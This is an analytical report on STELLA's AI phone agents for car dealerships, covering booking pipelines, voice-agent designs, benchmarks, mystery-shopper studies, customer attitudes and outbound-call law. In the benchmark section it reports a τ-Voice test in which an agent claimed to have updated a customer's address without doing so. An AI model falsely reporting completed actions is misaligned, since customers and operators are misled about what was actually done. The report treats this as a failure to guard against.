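Suppose a customer phones on Tuesday evening to book an oil change for Thursday morning. The dealership's phone system forwards the call to STELLA's voice agent, which the company says answers on the first ring at any hour. The Presidio Group says the agent can handle "unlimited" inbound calls at the same time. Any real system has some limit, but software can run each call as a separate session, so twenty people who call at once need not wait in a queue. STELLA Automotive AI said in 2022 that its receptionist tool worked with dealerships' existing internet phone systems.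 This saves the dealer from buying a new one, but the call then depends partly on equipment STELLA does not control, and it can fail if the phone system does not forward it or the internet connection is down.

The software then has to turn sound into words. A standard phone line carries only the lower part of the speech range, which makes consonants such as "s" and "f" harder to tell apart. The software can usually still recognize common words like "oil change" and "Thursday" because the rest of the sentence makes them easy to guess, but it often gets surnames and email addresses wrong. Accents make this harder. Bayside BMW's general manager said in the Telepathy Labs launch announcement that even the dealership's staff sometimes struggled to understand callers.

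The software must also judge when the caller has finished speaking, and many systems use a small model called a turn detector to do this. OpenAI's *Continuous voice interaction with GPT-Live* explains that guessing too early cuts the caller off, while waiting too long makes the reply feel slow. A bad guess can also cause a wrong booking. If the caller says "Thursday morning... no, sorry, Friday", a system that acted at the pause may already have reserved Thursday. The survey *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "commitment boundary" for the point where a provisional interpretation becomes a stored record or an executable request. Looking up Thursday's slots does no harm if the caller then changes the day, but reserving one can leave the wrong booking in place, so a sensible agent repeats the details and waits for a yes before it books.

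A language model works out the request by filling in a kind of form, with entries such as "oil change", "Thursday" and "before noon". It also has to pick the right operation code, or opcode, the dealership's short code for a job. myKaarma's *STELLA Automotive AI*, a product page from a company whose scheduler connects to STELLA, says the tool works with more than 250 opcodes. The caller may not notice a wrong code, but the workshop might then set aside half an hour for a major service that takes three hours.

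The agent also has to identify the customer's car. STELLA guesses the vehicle from the caller's phone number, which works well when the number belongs to one person with one car, but less well for a family with three cars or someone calling from the office. In those cases the agent should ask which car the customer means, and may have to take a name or registration number, where speech recognition errors are most likely.

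Next, the software checks the scheduler for open times on Thursday morning that are long enough for the job. Availability can depend on technicians, service advisers and transport. If the customer needs a ride to work and the shuttle leaves only at 8:00, a 10:30 slot won't work. The lookup may take a few seconds, and silence makes people think the call has dropped. OpenAI lets developers fill the gap with short phrases such as "let me check that".

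When the customer chooses 8:00, the software sends the booking to the scheduler, which should reply that it has saved the appointment. Someone else may have taken the slot in the meantime. If the scheduler saves the appointment but its reply is lost, a second attempt could create a duplicate. *Jarvis* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that coordinates voice agents with slower background work and prevents duplicates by returning the earlier receipt whenever the software sends the same request again.

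The worst outcome is that a customer arrives for an appointment that does not exist. In tests reported in *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), one agent told a simulated customer "I've updated your shipping address" without having sent any instruction to change it. The safest protection is for the software to retrieve the saved appointment from the scheduler and check it against the customer's request before telling the customer it is booked.

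The agent then tells the customer the result. STELLA Automotive AI says its reception tool uses wording that the dealer has approved, which should reduce the risk of odd promises but cannot prevent a wrong time in an approved sentence. The customer may also interrupt before the agent says the time. The customer usually gets a confirmation by text or email, which gives them a chance to spot mistakes. The confirmation helps most if its details come from the scheduler's saved record, because a message based on the agent's own notes would repeat any error in them. STELLA does not say in its public descriptions which system sends the confirmation.

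STELLA says the whole booking takes less than two minutes, but small error rates add up even in a short call. The call has eight steps: answering, recognizing speech, interpreting the request, finding the customer, reading the available slots, writing the booking, replying and confirming. If each step worked 98% of the time and nobody caught the errors, only about 85% of calls would go right. At 99.5% per step, about 96% would. Callers catch many errors when the agent repeats the details, so a well-designed agent can do better than these figures.

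### Two ways to build a voice agent

The older design uses three models in sequence. The first turns speech into text, the second is a language model that decides what to do and writes a reply, and the third turns the reply into speech. The newer design uses a single model that takes in and produces speech directly.

The delays in a chain add up. As an illustration, if the software waits 0.5 seconds to be sure the caller has finished, then takes 0.2 seconds to recognize the words, 0.5 to begin a reply and 0.2 to begin speaking, the caller waits 1.4 seconds. Developers can shorten the total by starting one stage before the previous one ends. A single model avoids the handoffs, and some single models can listen and speak at the same time, which is called full duplex. Xu and colleagues cite a theoretical delay of about 0.16 seconds for Moshi, a full-duplex research model.

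Commercial systems have been slower. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that GPT-Realtime-2, a single-model system, took 1.12 seconds to produce audio at its lowest reasoning setting and 2.33 seconds at a high one. The article says live conversation works better with delays below half a second. Faster replies were also less accurate. On a test of spoken questions, the model scored 96.6% with high reasoning and 71.8% with minimal reasoning. Ray and colleagues measured 0.90 to 1.15 seconds for three slightly older single-model systems, averaging the time they took to start a reply and to stop when a caller interrupted. A pause of one or two seconds is noticeable, but most people would probably accept it from a service department, especially if the alternative is being on hold.

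A chain of separate models is easier to inspect and control than a single model. If a customer who asked for an oil change ends up with a brake appointment, the transcript shows whether the error came from the speech model or the language model. A developer can also check the text of a reply before the caller hears it, or replace one model without changing the others. But the transcript leaves out tone of voice and overlapping speech, and any recognition error passes to the next stage. A single model can keep the tone and overlap, though Xu and colleagues note that it makes intermediate decisions less visible, particularly when the same model also plans and uses tools.

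Cost is harder to compare, because a chain's price depends on its parts, and developers can save money by using a small language model for routine calls. For single models, *Benchmark Trade-offs Define Voice Agent Performance*, a web summary of industry news, lists prices of $0.023 a minute for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and $0.096 for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5. At those prices, a two-minute booking would cost about 5 or 19 cents in model fees. Both are far less than the $220 or more in gross profit on an average customer repair order. The difference matters more to the supplier, which would pay about $146,000 more for a million such calls with OpenAI's model.

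Some recent systems combine the two designs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API* describes a full-duplex voice model that keeps the conversation going while a text model, such as GPT-6 Astra, does the harder reasoning and operates the tools. This suits appointment booking, where replies must be quick but choosing the right job and time slot takes care.

#### What STELLA has said about its own technology

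The only underlying technology that STELLA appears to have named is "Tiger Sharp AI", which Telepathy Labs developed (STELLA Automotive AI, 2022). The word "proprietary" in Auto Remarketing's report on the Series B could mean that STELLA trained its own models or wrote its own software around models from a company such as OpenAI or Google. Many software companies do the latter, which can still take a lot of skill.

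The original product was probably a chain of separate models. Telepathy Labs described its platform as a mix of speech, voice and semantic technology, and STELLA was on the market well before single speech models were widely available to developers. The company could have changed the design since. It has not published its response delay. The "under two minutes" figure covers the whole booking, whose length depends as much on the number of questions as on the speed of each reply.

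### Why the links to dealership software matter

A voice agent needs permission to read and write data in the scheduler to book an appointment itself. Without a link to the scheduler, it can only take down what the customer wants and leave an employee to enter it. The customer hangs up without a firm appointment, and the employee may find that the requested day is full. With read-only access, the agent can offer times that are actually open, but someone still has to type in the booking.

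Direct access to dealerships' software is a large part of STELLA's sales pitch. STELLA Automotive AI (2023) announced a read-write link to Xtime, Cox Automotive's scheduler, and said it saved dealers from re-keying appointments. An earlier link to Reynolds and Reynolds covers dealerships that use the ERA-IGNITE or POWER systems. According to STELLA Automotive AI, that link lets the software enter data and manage operation codes "just like a service advisor would do". It uses the Reynolds Certified Interface program, Reynolds's approved route for outside software.

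Without certified access, outside software usually logs in with an employee's password and copies information from the screen. That can break whenever the DMS supplier redesigns a page or blocks the login, and it may give the software access to far more data than it needs. An approved connection is more stable, and the supplier can limit what passes through it. But the supplier can also change the terms or the price, and its approval isn't evidence that the voice agent understands callers well.

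The Dealer-FX link brought STELLA into that company's ONE Platform software. In STELLA Automotive AI's announcement, Sands said the link completed "a vital piece of our puzzle" and gave STELLA "vast coverage" of North America. A manager at Valley Hi Toyota said the dealership had been waiting for it, which suggests that its absence had held back at least some use of the product. The link lets STELLA compete for a dealership's business, but it is not exclusive. Dealer-FX had announced a link to Brooke.ai, another voice assistant, a day earlier, according to Auto Remarketing's *Another day, another integration*.

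STELLA now seems to connect to a fairly broad range of dealer software. Toma's *Stella*, a rival's profile based on vendor-provided and public information, lists connections to five DMSs (CDK, Reynolds, Tekion, Automate and PBS) and five schedulers (Xtime, myKaarma, Dealer-FX, UpdatePromise and WiAdvisor). It does not specify whether every connection can both read and write data. A dealer might also need another product to use a connection. For example, myKaarma does not charge for its connection but requires its Scheduler+ software.

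Each link takes work to build and maintain because suppliers store the same information in different ways. For example, one may list a customer's cars under a phone number and another under an account number. Shared standards can reduce that work. STELLA joined the main standards body for dealership software in September 2022 (STAR, 2022), but the company does not seem to have said how many of its links use the standards.

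#### When two systems disagree

The DMS and the scheduler often hold overlapping records, which don't always match. The scheduler might show Thursday at 8:00 as free even though an adviser has promised it to another customer and noted that only in the DMS. Or the DMS might list a car the customer sold last year, while the scheduler lists the new one. If the agent uses the wrong record, it can double-book the workshop or reserve time for the wrong vehicle.

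Developers can handle most of these conflicts with a few rules. They can decide which system to trust for each kind of information, such as the scheduler for free times and the DMS for repair history. The software should recheck the slot immediately before booking it and read the appointment back afterwards. If the two systems still disagree, the agent can offer another time or pass the problem to an employee. Xu and colleagues describe a similar sequence for any action, in which the voice agent checks the result against what the user wanted, corrects or compensates for a mismatch, and tells the user what happened.

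UpdatePromise's *STELLA AI Integration* says that the appointments STELLA books reach UpdatePromise's scheduler in real time and take account of the workshop's capacity. That should prevent many double bookings, but not conflicts with an appointment that exists only in another system or on paper. STELLA has not explained publicly how it resolves such conflicts. A dealer could test this by starting a booking call, having a colleague take the slot by hand before the caller accepts it, and seeing what the agent does.

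### Passing the call to a person

The agent usually transfers a call because the caller asks for a person or wants something the agent cannot do. A developer may also set the agent to transfer a call after it has failed to understand the caller twice, or when the scheduler stops responding. Some requests should go to a person or another service at once. For example, myKaarma says STELLA can send calls from stranded drivers to emergency roadside assistance.

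STELLA Reception then uses the caller's own words to work out where the call should go. "I'm calling about the part you ordered for my car" could mean the parts department or the service adviser handling the repair, so the agent may need to ask another question. It then signals the phone system to ring the extension it has chosen.

In the simplest kind of transfer, the agent disconnects as soon as it passes on the call. If nobody answers, the customer may reach voicemail or the phone may keep ringing, and the agent won't detect it. In a more careful version, the agent stays connected until an employee picks up. STELLA seems to offer something like this, since FordDirect says the reception tool can monitor lines, take messages and move the caller to text if staff are unavailable. These options let the dealership follow up, though the customer doesn't get an immediate answer.

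The employee also needs to know what the caller has already said. Vonage, which sells business phone systems, offers a "call whisper" that gives the employee some context before the conversation starts. A short note such as "oil change, Thursday, needs a loan car" would be enough. FordDirect says STELLA provides notes, alerts and call transcripts, but does not say whether the employee sees them before picking up.

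Deciding when to transfer a call to an employee is difficult. Early transfers leave employees with much of the work the dealer paid to avoid, but a frustrated customer can get stuck if the software keeps trying to handle the call. STELLA says its software handles "the majority of calls" but has not published its rules for when to transfer. The right settings probably differ between dealerships, because a transfer is much more useful when someone is free to answer.

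### How well do voice agents complete tasks?

The most useful general test is τ-Voice, which Ray and colleagues at Sierra developed with a researcher at Princeton. Sierra sells AI customer-service agents. The test has 278 customer-service tasks in retail, airlines and telecoms, such as changing an order or rebooking a flight. A language model plays the customer, and other software turns its words into speech, adding accents, background noise, interruptions and phone-line distortion. An agent passes a task mainly by leaving the company's database in the correct state, so it gets no credit for only saying it made a change.

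The tasks also exist in written form, so speech can be compared with text. The voice scores below come from the leaderboard that Wang and colleagues reproduce, and the text scores come from Ray and colleagues.

| System | Retail | Airline | Telecom | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra (voice model plus text model) | 79% | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 (single model) | 62% | 66% | 74% | 67% |
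| GPT-Realtime-2 (single model) | 47% | 58% | 22% | 42% |
| LiveKit chain using GPT-4.1 | 29% | 48% | 17% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1, text only | 76% | 53% | 34% | 54% |
| GPT-5, text only | 81% | 83% | 90% | 85% |

Voice agents have improved very quickly. Their best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, according to Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, and has since reached 82%. That is close to GPT-5's text score of 85%, but GPT-5 is now an old model. GPT-6 Astra would probably do better in text, so the gap between speech and text may still be more than three percentage points.

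The two GPT-4.1 rows give a better idea of how speech itself affects performance, since the language model is the same. GPT-4.1's average falls from 54% in text to 31% in the voice chain. The drop is much larger in retail, where agents have to collect many names, email addresses and order numbers, than with airlines. This fits Ray and colleagues' review of 91 failed calls, in which the biggest obstacle was confirming the customer's identity, because agents often got names and emails wrong even when the customer spelled them out. Caller ID should help STELLA avoid much of this problem with returning customers, but not with new ones.

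Accents affected some systems much more than others. In the retail tasks, they cut the success rate of xAI's system from 48% to 30% and OpenAI's from 71% to 60%, while Google's barely changed. The accents were synthetic, so the exact numbers may not hold for real callers, but the differences are large enough that a dealership in an area like Bayside BMW's should test any product with its own customers before relying on it.

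Booking an oil change is simpler than most τ-Voice tasks. *JoyAI-Talker* (2026) reports that a text-only model scored 96.6% and a speech model 98.6% on one set of requests that each needed one tool call. When a request needed several tool calls at once, the text model scored 61% and the speech model 44%. A caller who wants an oil change, a recall check and a loan car may therefore be much harder to serve than one who wants only the oil change.

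The closest published test to a service booking is the *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. People talk live with two unidentified voice agents on subjects such as booking a dental appointment, then say which they prefer. The firm also measures whether each agent completed the task. The best single model, Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0, succeeded 94.7% of the time, and the best chain, from ElevenLabs, succeeded 90.5% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so a chain can still be competitive for this kind of work.

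The language model explains only part of the results. Inworld's chain used the same one as ElevenLabs, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but completed only 69.9% of tasks. The two systems differed in their speech models and tool setup, among other things. When Wang and colleagues replaced only the software that coordinated a voice model with its background work, the effect was even larger, with the number of τ-Voice tasks solved rising from 29 to 192. With a different voice model, the same change raised it only from 29 to 38, so better coordination does not always help much. A buyer would learn less from the name of STELLA's language model than from how often the complete product books the right appointment.

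How good a voice agent sounds is also a poor guide to how many tasks it will complete. In the Artificial Analysis test, people most liked a version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which completed 74.6% of its tasks. Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 completed the most tasks but ranked ninth in preference. A dealer who chooses an agent after a pleasant demonstration could easily pick one that completes fewer tasks than its competitors.

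## Does AI on dealership phones work?

AI can book most routine service appointments over the phone, but nobody seems to have published good evidence that it brings a dealership more work than its staff would have booked anyway. STELLA's own results come from a few customers and have no comparison group. The best outside evidence comes from Pied Piper, whose testers pose as service customers and contact dealerships. Its published results do not separate AI products by supplier, so they are better evidence about the technology in general than about STELLA.

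### STELLA's own results

The most detailed results are still the launch figures from Bayside BMW in February 2022, when the software booked more than 400 appointments a month and handled over 60% of the BDC's service calls. Doug Foss, the general manager, said in the Telepathy Labs announcement that he at first worried customers wouldn't like talking to an AI, but that over 75% of them rated their calls 9 or 10.

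Telepathy Labs did not publish how many customers gave ratings or who collected them. People who hang up in frustration rarely answer a survey, so the score may leave out the worst calls. There was also no score for calls that staff answered, for comparison. The 400 appointments presumably include many that a person would have booked, and "managing" a call could include answering it and then transferring it. The figures are good evidence only that an early version of the product could take a large share of the calls at one busy dealership.

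An undated but probably newer figure comes from Sheehy Auto Stores, which invested in STELLA in December 2024. In a quotation that Toma reproduces from STELLA's website, Sheehy's BDC director, Michelle Paschall, says the group's Ford dealerships turn an average of 56% of "booking opportunities" into appointments, and the best one 70%. She says they did this without adding staff or extending hours, but she doesn't give the rate before STELLA, so we can't tell whether it improved. She also doesn't define an opportunity, which might include callers who only wanted a price.

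STELLA's technology also runs Reynolds and Reynolds' Appointment AI. An employee of Vaughan, a Texas dealership group, says in the undated Reynolds customer story *Vaughan Automotive Streamlines Service Across Four Stores with Appointment AI* that the tool created roughly 1,200 appointments in one month. That is about 300 per dealership, or 22% of the repair orders an average dealership writes in a month. The group's 17 BDC agents could then spend more time on outbound calls. Vaughan reported no figure for an earlier month, and a comparison would have been hard to interpret anyway because the group had also bought its fourth dealership.

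The vehicle-software company Solera sells another version of the product. On its page *ServiceAgent AI powered by STELLA*, it advertises an average satisfaction score of "80+%" without giving a date or method. That average can't be compared with Bayside's result, which is the share of customers who gave a 9 or 10.

These cases suggest that the software can take over a lot of routine booking. That could be worth paying for even if total bookings stay the same, since staff can do other work. But none of the customers reported how much they saved in wages or overtime, or how many appointments they would have missed without the software.

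### What mystery shoppers found in 2025

In July 2025, Pied Piper (2025) published the results of service calls to 2,105 dealerships in 26 of the largest US dealer groups. It scored each dealership from 0 to 100 using more than 30 weighted measures, such as how quickly the caller reached someone and whether the dealership offered a specific appointment.

At dealerships that used AI to answer service calls, the AI handled 91% of them without an employee's help. But customers got an appointment 86% of the time at dealerships that relied on AI, compared with 90% at those that relied on people. When the AI had to pass a call to an employee, the transfer failed 56% of the time. The caller might reach voicemail, wait on hold indefinitely or lose the connection.

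Out of 1,000 calls to the AI, 910 need no employee and 90 need a transfer. About 50 of those transfers fail, so about one caller in 20 asks for something the AI can't do and doesn't reach an employee. The average transfer came 88 seconds into the call, after the customer had already explained the problem.

Failed transfers could account for the whole difference in bookings. At the reported rates, 1,000 callers make 860 appointments with AI and 900 with people. If employees had answered the 50 lost transfers and booked appointments for 90% of those callers, the AI dealerships would have made 905. The 90% rate is probably optimistic, because transferred callers often have more complicated requests, but the estimate suggests that a dealership could gain more from having enough staff to answer transferred calls than from a slightly better voice agent.

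The 91% figure is also less impressive than it looks. If only 860 of 1,000 callers got appointments, at least 50 of the 910 calls that the AI "successfully" handled would have ended without one. Pied Piper did not explain the difference. The AI may have correctly told some callers that no suitable time was available, or the two percentages may cover different calls, since people sometimes answer the phone at dealerships that rely on AI.

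#### Did the AI give better service?

Calls that the AI completed scored 72 on average, compared with 64 for all the dealer groups. Pied Piper concluded that AI "now often outperforms human staff". The comparison is biased toward the AI because its average excludes calls it couldn't finish, while the dealer groups' average includes calls that went badly for any reason.

Pied Piper's figures allow a rough correction. Calls the AI transferred scored 50. If that average covers all transfers, the AI's calls as a whole scored about 70. If it covers only the calls that reached someone, and failed transfers scored zero, the overall average was about 67 or 68. Either way, the AI still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from eight points to between three and six.

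It is harder to tell whether employees handled transferred calls badly. A score of 50 is poor, but the AI had already taken most of the simple requests, and a customer with a recall and a strange noise would probably be harder to serve well whoever answered first. The long wait before the transfer may also have lowered the score.

The four-point gap in bookings could also be partly chance. Pied Piper did not publish how many of the dealerships used AI, but if 300 did and each got one call, the margin of error on the difference would be about four percentage points, as large as the gap. The study is therefore weak evidence that AI books fewer appointments than people, and somewhat better evidence that AI does not book many more during the hours the testers called.

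#### Why a few lost bookings matter

Small differences in booking rates can outweigh the savings on staff. If the AI saves three minutes of an employee's time on each of the 910 calls, and that time costs the dealership $25 an hour, it saves about $1,100. But it also books 40 fewer appointments than staff would, and those would have brought in roughly $8,800 to $10,800 in gross profit at the average value of a customer repair order. Even before its fees, the AI would cost the dealership more than it saved if about one in eight of those 40 customers took their car elsewhere.

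The AI would make up the 40 lost appointments if it also answered 47 calls that staff would have missed and booked 86% of them. A dealership whose phones go unanswered at night could easily miss that many calls in a month. So the product's value depends heavily on how many calls the dealership misses now.

Estimates of that starting point differ widely. The trade news outlet Car Dealership Guy (2026) reported in February that dealers miss one in three service calls during rush hours, in an article promoting an AI adviser as a remedy. The dealership-software company CDK puts the average hold for service at 9.3 minutes and says 29% of service customers have difficulty scheduling by phone, according to CBT News' *CDK finds phone friction persists at dealerships as AI adoption grows*. But Pied Piper's testers waited on hold for more than two minutes on only 2% of calls in 2025. CDK's figure may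 be higher because it averages only the calls that went on hold, or because it relies on customers' memories of their waits. A dealer should measure its own missed calls before relying on any of these figures.

### The position in 2026

The latest study of dealer groups, Pied Piper's *MileOne Autogroup Ranked Highest in New 2026 Service Scheduling Effectiveness Omnichannel Study* (2026), is larger and covers websites as well as phones. It was published on 13 July and reports on 4,163 service requests across all the dealerships in 31 groups. Phone service scored 61 on average and websites 71, according to *Web-based service scheduling more effective than phone calls at dealerships* (2026) in Automotive News. Fran O'Hagan, Pied Piper's chief executive, said websites scored higher because there is less room for human error online. Callers also tend to have more complicated requests than people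 who book online, so some of the difference may come from the medium rather than the people answering.

Roughly one in three attempted transfers from AI to a person failed, about a minute and a half into the interaction. O'Hagan gave the example of a customer who wants an oil change but also has a recall and might need a loan car. The AI can handle the oil change but has to transfer the call when the other questions come up. In Car Dealership Guy's *Consistency leads MileOne to top of service scheduling effectiveness study* (2026), he also said that several of the five highest-ranked groups did not use AI at all, which suggests that dealerships can give good service without it.

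Pied Piper's 2026 release has no new comparison of booking rates at AI and human-run dealerships. The 2025 figures, 86% and 90%, are therefore the most recent, though voice agents have improved a lot since then.

#### Which figures can be compared?

The drop in failed transfers from 56% in 2025 to about 33% in 2026 doesn't show that phone transfers improved, because the 2025 figure covers only phone calls and the 2026 figure combines phone and website chat. If half the 2026 transfers came from chats and only 10% of those failed, the phone failure rate would still be 56%.

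The samples also changed. *MINI USA Leads Auto Industry in 2025 Study Ranking Service Scheduling Effectiveness* (2025), a Pied Piper ranking of car brands released between the two group studies, had worse phone results than either of them.

| | Dealer groups, July 2025 | Car brands, September 2025 | Dealer groups, July 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sample | 2,105 dealerships | 4,887 requests | 4,163 requests |
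| Contact method | Phone | Phone and website | Phone and website |
| Average phone score | 64 | 58 | 61 |
| Callers without an appointment | 9% | 19% | 12% |
| Failed AI transfers | 56%, phone only | No figure | About 33%, phone and chat |

The studies in the table covered different dealerships, which probably explains most of why phone service seems to get worse and then better within a year. The brand study covered every major brand's dealerships, while the group studies covered only large companies, and the 2026 study added five groups.

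The results for independent garages are another reason for caution. In 2025, four chains including Midas and Firestone offered an appointment on 79% of calls. In 2026, Pied Piper reported a "mission failure" rate of 5% for the same four chains. A mission failure is a call on which the customer cannot schedule service because no time is available, nobody responds or the dealership insists on a vehicle identification number. The garages are unlikely to have cut their failures from 21% to 5% in a year, so the sample or the counting method probably changed.

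The scores of 61 and 71 may describe the wider auto industry rather than the 31 groups alone. Their simple average is 66, which matches the average overall score for the "total auto industry" in Pied Piper's (2026) ranking chart. The chart gives the groups an average of 69.

Comparisons within a single study are much safer. In 2026, callers failed to get an appointment 7% of the time at the top six groups and 25% of the time at the bottom four. That gap is far larger than the 2025 gap between AI and people, so how a group runs its service department seems to matter more than whether it uses AI.

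Overby (2026), in *VW dealers earn No. 1 ranking for service scheduling effectiveness*, reported a newer brand study in September that ranked Volkswagen first. Its scores, like those in the 2025 brand study, are not an update of the group results.

### Why the studies can't settle the question

The dealerships chose whether to use AI. A dealership might buy it because its phones were already going unanswered, and poor results afterwards might still be an improvement. Or a well-run dealership might adopt it early and score highly for reasons unrelated to the software. Without knowing how each dealership performed before, outsiders can't tell which effect is larger.

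Pied Piper also made its 2026 requests during normal service hours, and probably did the same in 2025, so its results leave out much of the time when AI should help most, such as nights. *How Car Dealerships Are Using AI to Upsell Service*, an undated Consumer Reports guide, describes calls to several AI-equipped dealerships outside working hours. The testers got upcoming appointment times instead of a message to call back later. The check was informal, but the result fits the vendors' main selling point.

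Pied Piper has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells ongoing measurement to dealers. Cameron O'Hagan, a vice president, said AI breakdowns are "often invisible unless they're measured independently", which is also a reason to buy the company's services. Zulovich (2026) reported its latest measurement products in August, in *Pied Piper launches 2 new dealership performance monitoring & alert programs*. Four of the five highest-ranked groups use its measurement program. They may rank highly because the program helped them improve, or because they know what earns a high score.

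This interest gives Pied Piper a reason to find hidden problems, but no obvious reason to favor people over AI. The problem it describes is real, because with the simplest kind of transfer, the software can't detect when nobody picks up. A vendor's own dashboard could therefore show much better results than callers experience. Pied Piper (2026) found a similar weakness in sales inquiries sent through dealers' websites, where questions were twice as likely to go unanswered when the AI needed a person to step in.

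#### What MileOne and West Herr tell us about STELLA

MileOne and West Herr, both STELLA investors, finished first and second from last in the 2026 ranking, with 80 and 52 points. Neither result is evidence for or against STELLA's product, because Pied Piper did not name the AI suppliers, and the groups' investments do not show that their dealerships used STELLA on the calls in question.

The scores also cover many things that a phone tool does not control. Randy Brobston, who runs MileOne's customer information center, credited consistent processes, good teams and the group's call center. West Herr's customers waited more than five days on average for the first available appointment, and a voice agent can't shorten that wait if the workshop is full. West Herr's websites were also among the least likely to send confirmations by both email and text. Its phone results had also been weak in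 2025, when it offered appointments on fewer than 80% of calls.

### What do customers object to?

Many customers dislike talking to AI but will accept it for a simple booking. *Four in 10 motorists still refuse to use AI* (Car Dealer Magazine, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 UK consumers for Moneypenny, which sells call answering by people and by AI. In the survey, 41% said they would not be happy to use AI for any contact with the motor trade. Refusal was more common among baby boomers (52%) than among Generation Z (31%). But 34% of respondents would be happy to use AI to book a service or the annual roadworthiness test, and 10% to buy or sell a car.

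Customers' answers about AI in surveys depend a great deal on the alternative they are offered. Metrigy, a research firm, asked 503 consumers to choose between a person and an AI agent, and 84.7% preferred the person. Most still did when assured that the AI would solve their problem. *7 in 10 Car Owners Choose Voice AI Over Hold Times*, a survey by Telnyx, which sells voice AI, found that 64.2% of car owners preferred AI scheduling to waiting on hold. Both results can be right, since a customer who would rather talk to a person may still choose AI if the person isn't available right away.

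Customers' most consistent demand is to be able to reach a person. In a Gartner (2026) survey of 3,566 customers across industries in February and March, 87% said this option was essential when companies use generative AI for customer service. Half said the AI made their interactions easier. Gartner advised companies against making AI a mandatory first step for every issue, but many dealerships use it that way on the phone.

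People also object to being misunderstood. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a poll of 1,001 US adults for Parloa, which sells AI customer-service agents. More than half said they had tried to get around a bot. A bot that "doesn't understand me" was the top complaint for 25.9%, slightly ahead of long holds at 22.8%. But 85% said they would be likely to accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten.

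Tangermann thought such a system was still far away. For simple service bookings, though, Pied Piper's 2025 figures for AI were already close to that level, with 91% of calls handled and 86% of customers getting an appointment. AI might take longer to become as reliable on calls about recalls or unexplained noises.

Sales pressure is a different kind of complaint, because a voice agent that works well could make it worse. In demonstration calls that Consumer Reports listened to, Pam, a rival of STELLA, always offered an alternative when a customer gave a reason for declining an appointment. Consumer Reports worries that software can make far more sales pitches than a person can, and more persistently. Employees make sales pitches too, although Pied Piper's 2025 brand study found an attempt to sell an additional service on only 18% of calls. Pied Piper ties its scores to practices likely to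 raise service revenue as well as loyalty, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean customers liked the call.

Some of the hostility is toward AI in car buying generally. In *9 Unsettling Ways AI Is Warping The Dealership Experience*, published in the car magazine Jalopnik, West (2026) argued that AI will make car buying even worse, with "extra steps nobody asked for". The software does add a step for callers who would otherwise have reached an employee immediately, but it probably saves one for those who would have reached voicemail.

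Vendors mostly reply that AI should handle simple requests and leave the rest to people. Casey Lewis of Moneypenny made this argument about the UK survey. Sanjay Varnwal, chief executive of the dealership AI company Spyne, told Consumer Reports that customers "should not have to argue with the system to reach a person". He also said customers do not have to repeat themselves after a transfer. Another vendor, DealerIQ, stressed that AI keeps a dealership open at all hours.

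These are reasonable answers, but they depend on someone at the dealership being free to take the call. Software can correctly recognize that a customer wants a person and still transfer them to a phone nobody answers. Pied Piper's transfer results suggest this happens often enough to be the vendors' most serious problem with customers.

How callers behave may eventually matter more than what they say in surveys. Consumer Reports noted that in demonstration calls, Pam mispronounced "Nissan" and interrupted callers to read out a 17-digit vehicle number, yet the customers seemed comfortable. The company chose those calls, so they may not be typical. Still, people often tolerate an awkward conversation if it is short and gets them what they want.

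### How to measure added bookings and profit

A dealership group could test STELLA fairly and cheaply. If it planned to install STELLA in 40 similar dealerships, it could randomly pick 20 to start now, have the other 20 start six months later, and compare the two groups in the meantime. Random selection would make the dealerships with the worst phone service unlikely to all end up in the same group. Most groups introduce new software in stages anyway, so the test would add little delay, and it would provide the comparison group that the AutoPilot pilot lacked.

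Randomly assigning individual calls within one dealership could give misleading results, though it seems simpler. If the software took half the calls, employees would have more time for the other half and would answer them faster than usual, so the test would compare AI with an unusually well-staffed team.

The main result should be completed customer repair orders from the DMS, whether the customer booked by phone, online or in person. An AI could book 300 appointments a month without adding any repair work if most of those customers would otherwise have used the website or called back. Appointment counts also include customers who never arrive. The group should include every call at any hour, even those where the caller hung up before anyone answered, because missed calls don't appear in booking records.

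The software would probably help a dealership with idle technicians much more than one whose technicians are all busy. If they are all busy, extra bookings only lengthen the wait, and some customers may leave because of it. The test should therefore record the technicians' billed hours and the time to the first available appointment.

A six-month test would give a much clearer answer than the one-month results vendors like to quote. If a dealership's monthly repair orders typically vary by 10% for unrelated reasons, a one-month test with 20 dealerships in each group could measure the effect only to within about six percentage points. Over six months, the margin would fall to about 2.5 points, provided the monthly variations are independent.

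That would be precise enough to detect a commercially important gain. A 5% increase at an average dealership is about 68 more repair orders a month, worth roughly $15,000 to $18,000 in gross profit if they are all typical customer orders. The group would then calculate its added profit by including any savings on wages and subtracting the software's fees and the cost of fixing wrong bookings. STELLA does not appear to publish its prices, so only a customer could do the full calculation.

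If the group had enough dealerships, it could assign a third set to spend the same money on more call staff. A dealer can get faster answers by paying for either AI or staff, and several of Pied Piper's highest-ranked groups seem to have done it with staff alone. STELLA's investors together own enough dealerships to run this test. The result would be most convincing if the investors had an outside researcher analyze it and agreed in advance to publish it regardless of the outcome.

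## What is the new outbound product, and which laws govern its calls?

Catalyst is software that contacts a dealership's customers. It carries more legal risk than STELLA's call-answering products because US law restricts artificial-voice calls mainly when the business starts the call. A dealership generally needs the customer's consent before the software dials, and each unlawful call can cost $500 to $1,500.

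### Whom Catalyst contacts

Toma's profile of STELLA lists six uses for Catalyst: sales, service, recalls, defectors, telematics and declined services. Defectors are customers who have stopped coming. Telematics is data a car transmits, such as its mileage or a warning light. Declined services are repairs that an adviser recommended and the customer refused. The profile lists phone, text and email as channels for STELLA as a whole, so Catalyst probably uses all three. Solera's version of STELLA's software also offers outbound calls to schedule service.

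STELLA has not published how Catalyst chooses people to call, but it probably searches the dealership's records. If an adviser noted worn brake pads in March and the customer declined the repair, the software could find that entry in June and check whether a later repair order covers it. For recalls, it would also need the carmaker's list of affected vehicles.

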